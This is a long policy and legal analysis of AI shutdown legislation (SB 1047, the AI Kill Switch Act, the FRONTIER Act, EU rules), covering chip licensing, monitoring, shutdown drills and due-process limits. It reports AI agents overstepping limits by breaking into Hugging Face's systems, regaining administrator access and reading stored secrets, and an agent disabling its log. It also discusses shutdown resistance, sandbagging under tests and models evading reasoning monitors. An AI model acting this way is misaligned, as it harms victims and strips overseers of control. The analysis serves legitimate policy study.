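SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of the model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. The developer would have stopped its own inference service, and with it the lead and checking agents. The payment agent would probably have kept running, because Cloud B controlled that copy of the model. The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only for customers using enough computing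 power to train a covered model, which is far more than a company paying invoices would use.

Lieu's draft House bill has a similar gap. It requires a company to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity," but doesn't make clear whether Cloud B's copy counts as the developer's. Homeland Security could send Cloud B a separate order if Cloud B earned enough from the model to be a covered company itself.

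The same draft defines an AI system broadly enough to include software that "operates autonomously through the utilization of" AI. That arguably covers the harness as well as the model, so an order to shut the technology down could apply to the whole agent. But the payments company, which runs the harness, would not be a covered company. The script would fall outside even the broad reading, because it runs without AI once the lead agent has written it.

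The developer's duty to notify users begins only after the order, and the draft doesn't require the developer to give customers time to finish what they are doing.

The FRONTIER Act treats copies much more carefully. Under the House text, an order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts together with them in the activity it restricts. Cloud B hosts its copy under an agreement with the developer, so it would very likely be bound once it knew of the order. The payments company's fine-tuned copy counts as a modified model, so the order would apply to it. But if the company downloaded the model months earlier and runs it alone, it is hardly acting together with the developer, and the order would not bind the only company that could switch that copy off.

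If the order reached Cloud B, the payment agent would stop after 212 payments, but the ledger would still show 200. The script would then send the full $1 million, including the $60,000 in duplicates. A FRONTIER order that stopped more of the agents could therefore leave the company worse off than the narrower shutdown under SB 1047.

Commerce could avoid this by restricting only particular uses or channels of access. For example, it might bar agents from making payments with the model but leave the rest of the service alone. Every order must also include a timeline for compliance, so Commerce could require payments to stop immediately and give Cloud B an hour to shut down the rest. But the bill doesn't require Commerce to consider half-finished work.

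Europe's Article 14 does better on this point. It requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can use a "stop" button or something similar to bring them to a halt "in a safe state." Because the requirement applies to the system in use, the stop should cover all four agents, whichever copies they run on, and a sensible designer would include the script. But the article covers only high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so an agent that just pays invoices would normally fall outside it. And if a fault affects every customer of the same model, a stop button in one company's office can't stop the other customers' agents.

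If an order under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act disconnected the company's machines on Cloud B from the internet, the script couldn't reach the bank at 6 p.m., so the company would lose no money. The company would also struggle to reach those machines to find out what had happened. Tom's Guide reports that the bill would ban acquiring and distributing superintelligence as well as developing and deploying it, so even downloading a copy would be illegal.

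The bill is less clear about modified versions. The early summary by Sanders and Casar included the phrase "easily be modified," but the definition the sponsors gave on the day they unveiled the bill, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, does not. If the bill also omits the phrase, a developer could publish a model that falls just short of the definition and let someone else make the final modification.

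None of the three federal bills clearly deals with an agent built from several companies' models. If the payment agent had used a rival developer's model, an order against the first developer would not have affected the agent.

### Copies that the developer can't recall

An early version of SB 1047 worried people who publish open-weight models, because it seemed to make developers responsible for shutting down copies they could no longer reach. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, narrowed the duty to models in the developer's control. The change was fair, since the law shouldn't require the impossible, but it also let developers shrink their duty by publishing the weights.

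Lieu has mostly defended his bill by pointing to models whose weights are secret. In an August interview, he said Congress needed to act that year because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That is a good argument for a switch at the developer, which can work when the developer holds every copy, but such a switch doesn't help with a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

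A government could still make open-weight copies harder to use. It could ask sites that host models to take the files down, and it could order cloud companies to stop running them. This would stop many businesses, which prefer to rent their computing and obey the law, but not a criminal with a private copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes. A determined group could run it on one server with eight 80-gigabyte chips, which has 640 gigabytes of memory.

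The only dependable time to stop an open-weight model is therefore before its release. The FRONTIER Act would help a little. It treats releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and Commerce could suspend the release if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. After release, tighter limits on credentials are the better defense.

### Locks on the chips

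If nobody can recall the weights, a government might instead control the chips that run them. In January 2024, two policy research groups, the Center for a New American Security and RAND, published studies of how this could work. Under one proposal, known as offline licensing, an AI chip would need a digitally signed license for a certain amount of use. When the license ran out, the chip would stop or slow down until its owner got a new one. A regulator could refuse to renew a smuggled chip's license without finding the chip.

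James Petrie published a simpler design that April. It would put the license check in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and use security features that some advanced chips already seemed to have. In principle, a manufacturer could add the check with an update, without waiting for a new generation of chips.

Congress has shown more interest in tracking AI chips than in switching them off. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, in order to catch smuggling. Even location checking was controversial. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, over suspected backdoors in a chip sold there. Nvidia's chief security officer replied in August that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any, because hackers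 could exploit them. By December 2025, Nvidia had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act would require chips to have a license or a lock.

Nvidia's security argument has some force. Anyone who stole the key that signs the licenses could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely, and anyone who blocked renewals could shut down data centers whose operators had done nothing wrong. Staggering the renewal dates would limit the damage from an outage, but it would also make the lock slower to take effect.

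Chip licensing is a poor way to stop a misbehaving agent. The chip can't identify which agent it is serving, so refusing a license could also stop a hospital's model that shares the hardware. A license that lasts 30 days could leave the agent running for most of a month. In the payments example, switching off the AI chips would not stop the script, which runs on an ordinary processor. Licensing is better suited to stopping someone from training or running a large model over many months, when the alternative is no control at all.

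### What a workable definition needs

Congress could fix most of these gaps by defining what must be true once a stop is complete. The definition should start with what the stop applies to. It would be better to name the agent together with its sub-agents, its credentials and any program or scheduled job it created that is still running, because "the model" is too narrow for an agent and "the technology" is too vague. A separate clause should cover the model itself, for cases where the fault could affect every customer, and specify whether modified versions count, as the FRONTIER Act does.

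The law also has to name a responsible party for each part, because no single company controls all of it. The developer can stop its own inference service, a cloud provider can stop the copy it hosts, and the customer can cancel credentials and delete scheduled jobs. Someone should coordinate them. In the example, that should probably be the payments company, since only it could find out about both the ledger and the script. If an official ordered the developer to act alone, the developer would comply promptly, and the result would be a $700,000 mistake. For a downloaded copy, the responsible party has to be whoever runs it, and Congress should accept that some of those people will ignore the order.

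A single time limit for the whole shutdown would be a mistake, because blocking new payments might take minutes while comparing the bank's records with the ledger could take an afternoon. A short deadline would lead companies to shut the agent off without cleaning up what it left behind, and a long one would let a dangerous agent keep acting. SB 1047 says "promptly" instead of giving a number, but an engineer can't tell from that which part to do first.

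The safe end state will depend on the work, so Congress shouldn't describe it for every industry. It could require companies that use agents for payments, medical care or critical infrastructure to write down their own safe state in advance and practice reaching it. For the payments company, that would mean no payments in progress, no live tokens, no scheduled jobs and a ledger that matches the bank's records. The rule should let a company stop an agent without first reaching that state when the delay would put people in danger.

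Restart conditions matter because a company losing money will want to switch the agent back on as soon as it can. Lieu's draft should borrow the FRONTIER Act's conditions for ending an order, including the requirement to describe any fix that could remove the danger. Before restarting, the payments company should issue new credentials, reconcile its records and find out why the lead agent switched off its log. If it can't find out why, it could still restart the checking agent and keep a person in charge of sending the money, since comparing invoices with delivery records does little harm.

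## Whether a shutdown order could work in time

The attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week when OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible. Before a federal official can order a shutdown, somebody has to notice the danger, trace it to a company and tell the government. No order could have come in time to stop the break-in. An order could still have helped prevent a second break-in, because OpenAI restarted its tests too early and later took nine days to shut down every version of the model.

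### Where the time went in July 2026

Stopping a system by federal order takes seven steps. This table sets the dates in OpenAI's technical report beside the drafts of the two main House bills:

| Step | July 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Almost eight days after the first command on Hugging Face's machines | No time limit | No time limit |
| Attribution | One day after the alert | No time limit | No time limit |
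| Report | OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later | 15 days after the company becomes aware | 72 hours after it has reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Official determination | None | No deadline; the Secretary must consult two other officials | No deadline; a preliminary determination is enough |
| Order | None | Possible once an incident has occurred | Takes effect when Commerce serves it |
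| Execution | Began within six hours of the alert and ended on July 29 | No fixed deadline | The order sets a timeline |
| Confirmation | OpenAI's own account | The company confirms and CISA verifies | Commerce decides whether the company has met the conditions for lifting the order |

Detection took up 97% of the time between the agents' first command on Hugging Face's machines and the moment responders began stopping the test runs. The agents ran that command at 16:07 UTC on July 11. The alert that finally led OpenAI to act came at 12:03 on July 19, and the first stop came at 17:37 that day.

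An order issued the moment the alert sounded would have stopped the agents at most five and a half hours sooner. In that time, OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets. According to Axios, these included credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Better alarms alone would not have solved the problem, because OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert. That decision is hard to judge from outside. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company's report for omitting its employees' reasoning. METR could not supply that reasoning either, because OpenAI had asked it to look only at later events, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

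Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face could do this without knowing whose agents they were, but an official can't order a developer to stop a model until the official knows who the developer is.

### What a federal order could have changed

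How much warning the government gets depends heavily on which event starts the reporting clock. Three events in OpenAI's timeline could have started it:

| Event | 72-hour report due | 15-day report due |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: staff link suspicious traffic to a test | June 30 | July 12 |
| July 5: responders find that someone has taken administrator control of an internal service | July 8 | July 20 |
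| July 20: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | July 23 | August 4 |

The government would have received a warning before the break-in only under a 72-hour deadline that started with one of the two earlier events. The 15-day deadline in Ted Lieu's bill would have been too long in every case. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. At that rate, roughly 160 an hour, the agents would take more than 58,000 actions in 15 days.

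The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have recognized this problem. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that their earlier draft also allowed 15 days. But the shorter deadline helps only if the early signs count as a "loss of control." The testing exclusion in Lieu's bill would probably rule out both early events.

If Commerce had received a report on July 8, it would have had three days to act before the break-in, about as long as it took to restrict Anthropic's models in June. It would have been harder to show an imminent catastrophic risk on the basis of a compromised software server inside OpenAI.

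A less drastic power would have been more useful at that point. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on July 7 after making repairs, and agents were back on the internet by 00:06 UTC on July 8. An official with the power to keep the tests paused until an outsider had checked the repairs might have prevented the whole attack. The corrective orders in Lori Trahan's planned revision might allow this, but the introduced bill has no obvious equivalent.

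After July 20, OpenAI was already trying to stop the model, so an order to do so would have added little. The requirement in Lieu's draft that CISA verify a shutdown could have helped more, because an inspector who asked for a list of every saved version might have found the one that OpenAI missed until July 29. But the draft sets no deadline for this inspection, and an inspection in August would have been too late to help.

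An order that named only the main research model would also have been too narrow, because it would have left agents on other models running. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. It would have been better to stop all tests of that type until OpenAI had removed everything the agents had left.

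The European Commission has had a comparable power since August 2. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the EU market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). But OpenAI never put its research model on the market, so the power might not have covered it. No public record shows whether the Commission has used the power.

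### Stops that companies operate themselves

If agents can take 160 actions an hour, the developer or an automatic system has to be the first to stop them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity starts only when staff get the alert. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, sets a goal of alerting them within 30 minutes of detection. Together, these periods could allow an hour of misbehavior after detection, but the agents took far longer than that to spread across Hugging Face's clusters.

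The more important change applies when staff are unsure. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop the June test unless they could show that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is plausible but generous, because OpenAI made it after learning what the agents had done. If it is right, staff could have prevented the break-in, provided they followed the new rule.

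Most of the automated part is unfinished. In its August report, OpenAI said it was still building:

- a system that ends a test if staff don't respond to an alert;
- a tool for stopping every test of a particular type, or every run of a particular agent, across the company;
- monitoring of all work in which a model has access to tools.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had previously monitored only its "highest risk workloads" closely. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told the magazine that keeping close track of agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring."

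On September 2, OpenAI told Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, that it was building automated shutdown. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not give them the logs from the July incident. Without them, Congress can't check how long each step took or whether the new monitoring would have worked. Lieu's draft would let the Secretary of Homeland Security subpoena documents, which may be one of the draft's more useful powers.

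OpenAI's automatic stops are more developed for customer use than for internal tests. Its page *Misalignment monitoring* says the system can block a conversation when it can recognize new requests as part of that conversation. For some other requests it only sends an alert, and it does not cover the Chat Completions interface. The July agents ran in internal tests, where stopping an agent still depends on staff. OpenAI accepts in *Path to Astra* that its safeguards must contain dangerous actions during development as well as after release.

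An automatic stop can come too late to prevent damage. The system reviews Astra's work while the agent keeps running, so OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* advises users whose chat has ended to check what the agent has already done. Making the agent wait for approval before each risky action would be safer but would slow ordinary work.

Monitoring is also expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a cost that a competitor could reduce by monitoring less, which is a good reason for a law to require monitoring from every large developer. The law should not rely on one method, however, because OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could, under adversarial conditions, evade its checks on their reasoning.

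Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown, according to Axios. Experts cited in SC Media's *AI kill switch legislation proposed amid concerns over rogue agents* favor several layers of containment, including limits on how fast an agent can act and barriers between networks. If an agent can take only 10 actions an hour instead of 160, staff who are unsure about its behavior have much more time to investigate.

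### How to test a shutdown capability

A company may have a written procedure and a working shutdown button and still fail to stop an agent at night. Regulators could test this with unannounced drills. An inspector would start a harmless agent that behaved suspiciously, then record when the monitor noticed it, when someone decided to stop it and when the last copy stopped. These times would show whether the company needed better monitoring, clearer authority or better tools.

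The inspector should also count the copies that kept running. A stop that reaches 99.9% of 10,000 copies leaves 10 running, and those could still do serious damage. A forgotten copy won't be on the company's own list, so the inspector should check that list against cloud bills and records of which chips were in use. The version that OpenAI found on July 29 had little traffic, so a test that measured only the share of traffic stopped could easily have missed it.

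Customers need to take part in shutdown drills too. A hospital could move one department to its backup system for an hour and measure how many test results arrived late. The drill should include turning the model back on, since recovery can be slow. On December 11, 2024, a new monitoring service accidentally overloaded OpenAI's systems, leaving the company's services badly degraded or unavailable for 4 hours and 22 minutes, according to its report *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*.

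A yearly drill would be weak evidence that a switch is reliable. Even if a switch works in all of 20 independent drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. A company would need about 300 successes in a row to show that the rate was below 1%. Staff can't practice a full shutdown 300 times, but software could test small, isolated groups of agents every day. OpenAI is already adding automatic checks of its detection systems and could extend them to the off switch.

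### Weighing a false alarm against a late stop

A company that stops its model at every alarm will do a lot of unnecessary harm. Suppose a model earns $10 billion a year, or about $27 million a day, and an outage costs customers four times what the developer loses. Each day offline would then cost the developer and its customers about $137 million, and a mistaken stop as long as OpenAI's 2024 outage would cost them about $25 million.

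Now suppose that stopping at once, instead of investigating first, would prevent $100 million in damage if the danger is real. Assume also that a real danger would force a shutdown sooner or later, so the outage itself is an extra cost only when the alarm is false. If *F* is the cost of a false alarm and *L* is the cost of stopping late, an immediate stop is worthwhile when the chance of real danger is higher than *F* / (*F* + *L*):

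| Length of a mistaken shutdown | Chance needed if a late stop costs $100 million | Chance needed if a late stop costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours 22 minutes | 20% | 2.4% |
| One day | 58% | 12% |
| One week | 91% | 49% |

Under Lieu's draft, a developer could wait a week for the Secretary to reconsider an order. With $100 million at stake, an official who expected a full shutdown to last that long should be 91% sure before ordering it, a level of certainty that would be hard to reach in an emergency. Officials could act with less certainty if the order lasted 24 hours and they could extend it after seeing more evidence. These numbers depend heavily on the assumed losses to customers. They also leave out possible deaths, which would justify acting on a much smaller chance.

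The calculation is very different for a single agent. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day, and one session every 100 days would cause $100 million in damage. Its monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 111,000 would be real.

Shutting down the whole model at every alarm would be unreasonable. But the average alarm represents about $900 in expected damage, so pausing the flagged session is worthwhile if the pause costs less than that, and for most sessions it would cost far less. If several sessions showed the same behavior, as hundreds did in July, real danger would be more likely and a wider stop could make sense.

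People can't review that many alarms. At 30 minutes each, 1,000 alarms a day would take 500 hours, or the full shifts of about 63 people. A company might make its monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real attacks. It would be better to pause single sessions automatically and reserve staff for the wider stops, though this would annoy customers. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI Astra* warned before the model's release that the safeguards could slow, pause or stop ordinary tasks.

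### Whether the system has a reason to cooperate

An agent rewarded in training only for finishing a task may resist being switched off, even without any fear of death, because it gets no reward if it is stopped. OpenAI trained its research model to be highly persistent, and found in the July tests that its models rarely gave up on a task.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, examines when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it. The machine tries to do what is good for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

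Suppose a machine can take an action that has a 60% chance of being worth $100 to a person and a 40% chance of costing them $100. Acting is worth $20 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the person knows whether the action would help and always decides correctly, letting them choose is worth $60 on average, because they allow the action only when it helps. The machine therefore does best by not disabling its off switch.

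This incentive disappears if the machine is certain that its action is good, because it has nothing to learn from the person's decision. It also weakens when people make mistakes. In the example, if the person decides wrongly more than 40% of the time, the machine does better by ignoring the switch. Frequent false alarms could therefore be a problem for this approach as well as for customers. Developers also don't yet know how to ensure that a large model has the right goal and the right uncertainty about it.

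Tests have found that some AI models interfere with attempts to shut them down, but researchers disagree about what this means. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, which reports some of these findings, says the cause is uncertain. A reader commenting on it suggested that a model may be echoing stories about rogue AI rather than trying to preserve itself, but that this could be just as dangerous.

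Whichever side of that dispute is right, a shutdown switch should work from outside the agent, using controls and credentials the agent can't reach. Such a switch would not have changed the outcome in June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test but decided to let it run.

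## Legal limits on shutdown orders and on an independent agency

A court can block a shutdown order even if the shutdown is technically possible. In their October article, Klaassen and Frazier ask who would activate an AI kill switch, what it would shut off, and when using it would be justified. They cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development paused. This concern may help to pass a bill, but a judge reviewing a shutdown order will ask what the official proved and whether the company had a fair chance to respond.

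Both of the main House bills let a cabinet secretary decide whether to order a shutdown. Most of the constitutional objections depend on when an order is justified, which is a much harder question than who should issue it.

Judges would probably become involved early in any attempt to force a shutdown. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines the crudest kill switch, cutting off a data center's electricity, and finds that neither federal nor state officials could do this quickly within the law. Backup power also kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. The paper concludes that if a company won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. The FRONTIER Act would shorten that route. Once the government showed that a developer had violated an order or was about to, the judge would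 have to order compliance, without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm.

### What an official would have to prove

Refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, explain. A pressure gauge can trigger one. No instrument can measure what an AI system intends, yet some of the proposed legal triggers depend on it:

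| Trigger | Must harm come first? | Best evidence | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage (AI Kill Switch Act) | Yes | Death records, insurance claims, system logs | Whether the AI system caused the harm |
| Interference with a shutdown instruction (AI Kill Switch Act) | No | The instruction and the logs that follow it | Whether something interfered or the switch just failed |
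| Concealment of a capability, intention or action (AI Kill Switch Act) | No | Differences between the monitor's records and other records | Whether the system hid anything or the monitor missed it |
| Pursuit of an unintended goal (AI Kill Switch Act) | No | Instructions, transcripts, repeated tests | What the goal was |
| Imminent catastrophic risk (FRONTIER Act) | No | Capability tests, assessors' reports | How likely the harm is, and how soon |

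The Hugging Face case shows how hard it would be to prove what goal an AI agent had. OpenAI and METR disagreed about why the agents attacked, even though both had full transcripts and weeks to study them. A system's written reasoning may not settle the question, because OpenAI has found that its newest models can sometimes evade checks on that reasoning.

Courts often infer what a person intended from what the person did, and they could do the same with an AI system. If an agent switches off its log just before a forbidden action and switches it back on afterwards, a fault is an unlikely explanation. Investigators could also put a copy of the model in the same situation many times to see whether it repeats the behavior. These tests require the model's weights, but under Lieu's draft the developer's duty to preserve them begins only when the Secretary issues an order, so the results may come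 too late to justify the order.

FindLaw asks how anyone will know if AI systems get very good at concealing what they can do. Testing gives part of the answer. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks when the instructions mention a safety test, and 85 of 100 similar tasks when they don't. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. An official could then show that the model performs worse when it appears to be under test, without proving anything about its intentions. The developer could still respond that the extra instructions had confused the model.

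That evidence would not be enough under Lieu's draft, which would not count concealment during a test as a covered incident, even though people are most likely to discover concealment during a test. The Secretary would have to show that the model had also hidden the ability from a monitor or shutdown mechanism in ordinary use.

Harm thresholds are easier to prove but slow to apply. Officials can count deaths within days, but they may need months to establish that a cyberattack caused $100 million in damage, and by then a shutdown order might be useless.

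Lieu's draft also differs from the FRONTIER Act in requiring an incident that "has occurred," which an official can often prove from records. It doesn't require the danger to continue, so the Secretary could apparently order a shutdown over an incident that the developer had already fixed, although the order would have to be proportionate to the incident's "immediacy." The FRONTIER Act requires a present or impending risk, which is what matters in an emergency, but showing that risk requires a prediction.

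At the hearing on a provisional order, Commerce would need only "adequate evidence." Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a supplier and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. This standard is well below the proof needed to win an ordinary lawsuit. It seems right for the first few days of an emergency but too low for a shutdown that lasts months.

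### Acting before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing first. A developer could argue that both bills reverse this sequence. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how much extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest in acting without that procedure.

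The government has a good reply, because the Court has long allowed officials to act first in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a coal mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger to the public. The law set fairly specific standards for the inspectors and entitled the operator to a decision on temporary relief within five days.

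Lieu's draft also gives the Secretary five days to reconsider an order, but its triggers are vaguer than the mining law's and don't require imminent danger, and a petition fails if the Secretary doesn't answer. The right to go straight to an appeals court helps, provided the court can act within days.

The FRONTIER Act's standard is closer to the mining law's, but its 45 days without ordinary court review are harder to defend. Commerce could cite *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), in which the Court let regulators suspend a bank president and take up to 90 days to decide whether to reinstate him. But a grand jury had already indicted him, so people outside the agency had found reason to suspect him. A licensed assessor's finding could play a similar role for an AI developer, but the bill doesn't require one, so the Secretary could issue a provisional order based only on the department's own judgment.

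A fair hearing also requires a company to know the case against it. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the government had to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence behind an order to sell its wind farms. The FRONTIER Act would go further by giving developers all the information the Secretary relied on. That may be too generous if some of it comes from spies, and the bill has no special procedure for classified evidence. Lieu's draft doesn't mention access to evidence.

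Lieu's draft raises a separate due-process problem of fair notice because it would also fine a company for failing to report a covered incident. A developer could fairly argue that it had no way to know when an agent's odd behavior became an unintended "goal." In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Court threw out penalties against broadcasters because the agency had not given them fair notice of what its indecency rules prohibited. Vague triggers matter less once a company receives an order, since it then knows what it must do.

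### Whether the First Amendment protects a model

A developer might argue that shutting down a model silences speech, either in the model's weights, which are a kind of computer code, or in its answers.

Code can be speech, but the government can still regulate what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program, because the order concerned what the program could do. The argument that a model's weights are speech seems weaker, since nobody can learn from reading a trillion weights the way programmers learn from reading each other's code.

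The law on chatbots' answers is less settled. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Even if other courts decide that it is, whether a shutdown order is legal will depend heavily on the reason for it. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore where prostitution was taking place, because the closure had nothing to do with the books. By the same reasoning, the government should be able to stop an agent that breaks into other companies' computers, even if the same model also writes essays.

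An order aimed at what a model tells people is legally riskier. If Commerce suspended a model because it could explain how to make a biological weapon, the order would depend on the content of the model's answers. A judge might then demand a much stronger justification, though preventing mass death is about as strong a justification as a government can have. The FRONTIER Act also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, which makes it easier to defend.

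The government's best precedent for a shutdown is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that threatened to take TikTok offline for about 170 million American users, because Congress had a national-security reason unrelated to what people said on the app. But Congress had passed that law specifically for TikTok and gave the company 270 days to find a buyer, so courts would probably defer less to an official who ordered a shutdown alone and overnight.

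The FRONTIER Act's 45 days without ordinary review would be a bigger problem if courts treated a model's answers as speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court held that a state film censor had to go to court promptly and prove that it could ban a film. The Act's delay would be hard to reconcile with that rule, at least if the order depended on what the model said.

### Retaliation and Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

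An official could also use a shutdown power to punish a company for criticizing the government. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favors limited regulation, thinks Lieu's bill is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyberattack, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a test of this danger. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, after it insisted on limits to military use of its models and spoke publicly about its concerns. Anthropic sued in two courts. They disagreed:

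- On August 27, a federal district court in California ruled for Anthropic. It found that the designation under one law was invalid and also an unconstitutional attempt to retaliate against the company for its public statements. It permanently blocked that designation.
- On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. It found no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy and concluded that Hegseth had acted because the company refused a contract term.

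By mid-November, Anthropic had challenged the second ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic's products from its contracts under the second law.

The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws. The law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers the same kind of risk from "any person." The dissenting judge thought both laws required a malicious supplier, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). But the courts also considered the same events and reached opposite conclusions about retaliation, so a developer that suspects a political motive can't count on a court to find one.

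The Washington ruling is a worse sign for developers because that court would also hear appeals under both House bills. Hegseth had skipped steps the law required before a designation. The judges called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. A future secretary could skip the procedures in an AI bill and hope for the same result. Still, the Pentagon was choosing what to buy, and courts might be stricter with an official who stopped a company from selling to anyone.

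The FRONTIER Act would make it hard for a company to bring a retaliation claim while a provisional shutdown order is in effect. During that period, the bill preserves claims that the section, or the Secretary's "structure or authority," violates the Constitution. A claim that the Secretary used a valid law to retaliate might not fit that wording. Courts are reluctant to read a law as barring constitutional claims, so a judge might hear the case anyway, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words. The bill also requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so the public might not learn the official reason for a six-week shutdown.

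The ruling could also conflict with Lieu's bill. The judges in Washington found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, they focused on whether a supplier could deny, disrupt or limit something the government needed. Lieu's bill would require developers to have that ability. The Pentagon could then treat a developer as a supply-chain risk partly for obeying another federal law. Congress should state that a legally required off switch can't count against a supplier.

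### Whether the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. A company that spent billions of dollars on a model could argue that a shutdown makes the model worthless. This argument would not usually block a shutdown order, because the normal remedy is compensation afterwards.

A takings claim over a temporary shutdown would probably fail. During the Second World War, the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that miners would work elsewhere. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners no compensation because it had not occupied or used the mines. A developer under either House bill would similarly keep its model. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court also refused to treat a 32-month ban on building near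 Lake Tahoe as automatically a taking. Judges in such cases usually consider the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Once Congress had passed a shutdown law, a developer would struggle to argue that a shutdown was unexpected.

The Sanders–Casar bill would face a stronger claim because it provides for destroying some systems and could make companies forfeit assets. The government could cite *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), in which the Court did not require Virginia to pay owners the value of infected cedar trees it cut down to protect nearby apple orchards. That reasoning applies well to a system that threatens people, but less well to one an official destroyed by mistake.

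Congress could still choose to compensate developers for mistaken shutdown orders. For a model earning $10 billion a year, a week offline would cost about $192 million in revenue. If a court later found that an order had no reasonable basis, the government could repay part of the loss from fees on large developers. This would make officials more careful, but it might also make them hesitate in a real emergency. Limiting payment to clearly unreasonable orders would reduce that risk.

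### How much Congress can leave to the agency

CyberScoop objects that Lieu's bill gives CISA too much discretion over what counts as a frontier AI risk, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. The legal version of this complaint is that Congress can't hand its lawmaking power to an agency, so it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow.

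Courts rarely accept the argument that Congress gave an agency too much discretion. The Supreme Court has struck down laws for this reason only in 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it upheld a telephone-subsidy program despite the agency's wide discretion over how much to collect. Both House bills give officials more guidance than many laws that courts have upheld. The most vulnerable clause, in Lieu's draft, lets the Secretary redefine which companies the law covers after considering any other factors "the Secretary determines relevant."

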